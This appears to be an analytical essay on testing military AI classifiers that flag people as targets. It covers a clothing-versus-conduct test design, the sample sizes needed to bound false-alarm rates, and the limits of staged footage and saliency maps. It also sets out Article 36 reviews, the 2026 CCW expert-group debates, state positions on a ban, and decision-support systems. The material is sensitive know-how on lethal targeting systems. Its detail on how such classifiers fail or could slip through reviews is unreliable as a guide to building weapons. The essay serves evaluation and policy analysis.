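| Rule | Firing, camouflage: flagged | Walking, camouflage: flagged | Firing, farm clothes: flagged | Walking, farm clothes: flagged | Accuracy over all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance decides | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Conduct reading decides | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
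| Both must point to a fighter | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

Comparing the two camouflage columns, which differ only in conduct, shows how much conduct matters, and comparing the two walking columns does the same for clothes. Testers who filmed only men in camouflage would get identical figures for the last two rules and might conclude that both depend on conduct. Testers therefore have to report all four results.

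A program that missed every attacker in farm clothes would not break the rule of distinction, but troops who relied on it for warnings would be in danger. The company also could not honestly say that the program recognises attacks.

Because each actor appears in all four clips, testers can also count how often changing only the jacket changes the answer. Suppose the program flags 60 of the 1,000 walking men when they wear camouflage and 60 when they wear farm clothes. The rates are equal, but if no man is flagged both times, the jacket changed the answer for 120 men.

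Testers should decide what counts as failure before they see any results. This program might fail if testers can't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 0.1% in either walking group, if it misses more than a fifth of attackers in either outfit, or if changing only the jacket changes more than 1% of its answers. The limit on missed attackers is necessary because a program that never flags anyone has no false alarms. A program that passes may still treat people unequally. If its false alarm rates were 0.09% in camouflage and 0.01% in farm clothes, a harmless man would be nine times as likely to be flagged in camouflage as in farm clothes.

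The results hold only for the threshold the testers used. If an officer later lowers it to get more targets, the program needs to be tested again. Testers could also show the same clips to trained analysts to compare people fairly with the program.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a program makes no errors on a group. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

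(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A test with the 1,000 actors could therefore show at best that the error rate in each group is below 0.3%.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed per group with no errors | Cases needed with one error | False alarms at that rate among 9,900 harmless people |
|---|---|---|---|
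| 5% | 60 | 95 | 495 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 1 |

In the district where 100 of 10,000 people were taking part in hostilities, the false alarm rate had to be about 0.1% for nine in ten flagged people to be participants. Showing a rate that low takes about 3,000 error-free cases in each harmless group. If the district had only ten participants, showing the rate needed would take about 30,000. If the program makes an error, testers can't keep filming until the figures look good enough, because the 95% guarantee holds only if they fixed their plan in advance.

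The trials must be independent, and 3,000 frames of one man are closer to a single trial. A common approximation for *m* clips of each person is

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between errors on the same person. With 30 clips of each of 100 actors and ρ at 0.2, the 3,000 clips are worth about 440 cases, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

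Each additional trait multiplies the number of clips needed. If testers also separate men from women, young from old, and day from night, the two harmless groups become 16 and need 48,000 clips. Some unacceptable error rates would still go undetected. If 20 groups each had a true error rate of exactly 0.1%, on average one of them would show no errors in 3,000 clips.

### Staged footage, edited footage and saliency maps

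The 3/*n* bound applies only to cases like the ones tested. Results from three thousand clips of actors in a Nevada field are weak evidence of how a classifier would perform in a market in Somalia. Actors also tend to make their actions clear, while a real gunman may sit behind a wall for an hour and fire for two seconds.

Synthetic footage is cheaper, and an editor can put any jacket on any man. But editing may leave traces around the jacket that a program could respond to. Testers can check for this by also replacing some farmers' shirts with other farmers' shirts, which should not change the program's output.

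A failure on staged footage is more informative than a success. A program that flags actors whenever they put on camouflage jackets will probably make similar errors in a war, but one that ignores the jackets may still react to a scarf that the testers didn't think to include. Testers could add real clips of armed herders from the area where the program would be used, provided someone had established what the herders were doing. Three hundred such clips would be far too few to show an error rate below 0.1%, but they could reveal a serious fault.

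A program that scores phone records needs a different version of the test. Testers could copy a man's record, delete his membership in a militant's group chat from the copy, and see whether the score falls. But a man outside the chat would probably also have fewer calls with its members, so the edited record may not resemble any real person's.

Developers sometimes offer a saliency map instead, a picture that highlights the pixels that most affected a score. Such a map can expose a crude shortcut, such as reliance on the sky. But a man's jacket and the movement of his arms occupy the same pixels, so if the map highlights his chest and arms, the program could be relying on either. A highlighted rifle wouldn't show whether the program had detected that he was aiming it. Changing the jacket and measuring the score tests much more directly whether the program relies on the jacket.

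The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), has prepared a manual of realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, each with questions about legal compliance. The manual is meant for legal analysis and doesn't measure performance, but testers could use its scenarios to choose situations to film.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't specify a test or an acceptable error rate, or require states to publish anything, so a state could review a classifier without checking whether it relies on clothes. But a reviewer can hardly judge whether a weapon that selects people is lawful without knowing how often it mistakes civilians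 for fighters and which civilians it tends to mistake.

In a session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none. The British delegate considered it particularly valuable for states to share their practice voluntarily, to build confidence in the reviews.

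No government seems to have released error rates by subgroup for a system that classifies people. Armies have some reason for secrecy, since an enemy who knew which clothes a program ignored could wear them. They could still publish the error rates for harmless people, which would reveal less. Türkiye's delegate said on the group's last day, according to a United Nations transcript, that nothing in its report should require states to share source code or training data, but states could publish error rates without sharing either.

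An army can also demand such results before it buys a program. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) describes a briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on procurement, the stage at which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. The army could write the failure criteria into the contract, while the developer still has a reason to accept them.

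### What the expert group agreed in 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. From 2024 to 2026 it drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. It adopted these elements, which don't bind states, by consensus on 4 September 2026.

According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft called for tests in realistic and variable operational environments. It also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable.

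Delegates then argued about how realistic a test had to be. In the United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate said that simulations must reproduce the circumstances of use. Mexico's delegate wanted realistic simulations partly because of possible algorithmic bias, and accepted an ICRC proposal to mention representativeness. Australia also wanted the word "realistic" restored. The United Kingdom preferred to require simulations only "when necessary", since other methods might establish how a weapon would perform. The British position is reasonable for a radar-seeking drone, which engineers can test against real radars. But a weapon that selects people would depend heavily on simulation and recorded video, because nobody can ethically test its false alarms on real civilians with live warheads.

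The draft also had provisions on bias, which Mozambique's delegate described as covering bias in data, bias in AI models and automation bias. Ukraine wanted the draft to say that states "must" reduce bias, because it regarded this as one of the precautions the law already requires. Peru proposed the wording "to the extent feasible". A state could satisfy either wording without measuring how much its classifier relies on a proxy, unless somebody specified what to measure.

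On 3 September the chair circulated a compromise draft. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new text asked only that systems "can be understood". After the group adopted its report, some delegates said what they thought was missing, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France's delegate listed the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations, and legal reviews of modified systems. The American delegate agreed that the group had needed more time to decide when and how states should review modifications. Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

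The gap on modifications is serious for classifiers, because retraining a classifier is a modification. D'Amour's experiments suggest that a weapon could pass its review and then, after an update, rely much more on clothes with no change in overall accuracy. Testers would have to repeat the two-by-two test after each update.

### Whether to ban weapons that target people

The ICRC wants rules that would make most of this testing unnecessary. It would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any others whose target profile represents people. It doubts that machines can assess people lawfully, and it also fears that police would adopt such weapons and that armed groups would acquire or misuse them.

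The ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that briefly carries troops and then returns to civilian service. A weapon that recognised the bus perfectly could still strike it after the troops had left. Earlier drafts of the group's text included this restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

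The restriction removes most of the difficulty about purpose and timing, but a weapon could still misidentify objects. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that even if all mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, a sensor may have detected an ice-cream van instead. Developers of a weapon that targets launchers would need their own two-by-two test, with launchers and vans each shown in deserts and in streets.

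States disagree about whether they need new law. Most of their positions are in the transcript of the United Nations preparatory meeting, but Türkiye stated its position on the last day of the expert group.

| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law applies fully, there is no convincing case for further restrictions, and each state should choose its own forms of human control |
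| United States | Clarify how existing rules apply to these weapons, and exchange national practice voluntarily |
| Türkiye | The group's work should not lead to a binding instrument |
| India | Continue discussions, and avoid stigmatising new technology |
| France | A mandate to negotiate is possible, but so are others that could win consensus |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments |
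| Austria and South Africa | Begin negotiations on the basis of the agreed elements |
| Panama | Negotiate a new protocol with prohibitions and specific regulations |

Russia also argued that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm, which may be true of some of them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the strongest version of this argument with its example of a small drone that kills fewer civilians than a bomb. The ICRC's ban would rule out that drone even if it had passed every test.

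Much of the disagreement is about whether testing could ever justify enough confidence in a weapon that selects people. Those who rely on existing law have to say that it could, because a commander must have some basis for believing that the weapon can distinguish. The sample sizes suggest how much evidence this would take, and even 48,000 clean clips might not be enough, because staged footage is weak evidence. Nobody has published anything close to that much, so for now the ban would require armies to give up an ability that no one has publicly demonstrated. This argument for the ban would be weaker if a state produced good results from realistic conditions, though the ICRC's concern about police and armed groups would remain.

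A third possibility is to allow such weapons only after they pass a published test. This would put the burden of proof on the army that wants to use them. It would also create pressure to design a test that existing weapons could pass. States would still have to agree on the limits that the 2026 text leaves out.

### The November review conference

Support for negotiations grew before the treaty's members met in November 2026. By September, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that would use the elements as a basis for negotiations. A year earlier, Brazil had spoken on behalf of 42 states. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations.

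On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only then whether it should be binding. The conference decides by consensus, so the United States and Russia were able to block a negotiating mandate, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

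The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it. The new mandate gives the group time to work on the testing and review provisions that France and the United States considered unfinished, so the delay could produce more precise rules. But if the instrument were not binding, each army could decide whether to follow them.

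### Decision-support systems

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the expert group's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by an operator. A program that lists people for officers to approve does not by itself fit this definition. An army could therefore comply with the ICRC's proposed ban and still score a city's residents from 1 to 100.

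The definition's boundary is not entirely clear. Aurel Sari argues in the EJIL: Talk! article that it may cover sensors and analytical software merely because they can feed a network that includes an autonomous weapon. Such components might then need review under Article 36, though he says it is unclear whether states intended this. The chair's explanation in the United Nations transcript supports a broad reading in one respect, since he said the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers built it for.

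He also distinguished between a category of targets, from which the weapon selects, and a specific group that the attackers have already selected, such as a particular formation. He implied that a weapon sent against such a group could fall outside the definition. If so, the rules might not apply when an officer identifies twenty soldiers and sends a drone after them, even if five surrender before it arrives. The ordinary law protecting people who surrender would still apply.

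National rules can leave the same gap. The Pentagon directive reproduced by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, covers the testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Its testing provisions apparently would not cover software that only recommends names to an officer.

SIPRI (2025) recommends that states consider a separate international process for decision-support systems, and that this process draw on what states have learned about human oversight and legal compliance from the talks on autonomous weapons. The two-by-two test would need little change for these systems, because a classifier can rely on a man's jacket whether its score goes to a weapon or to an officer. Testers would also have to measure how often the officer rejected false alarms after seeing the score.
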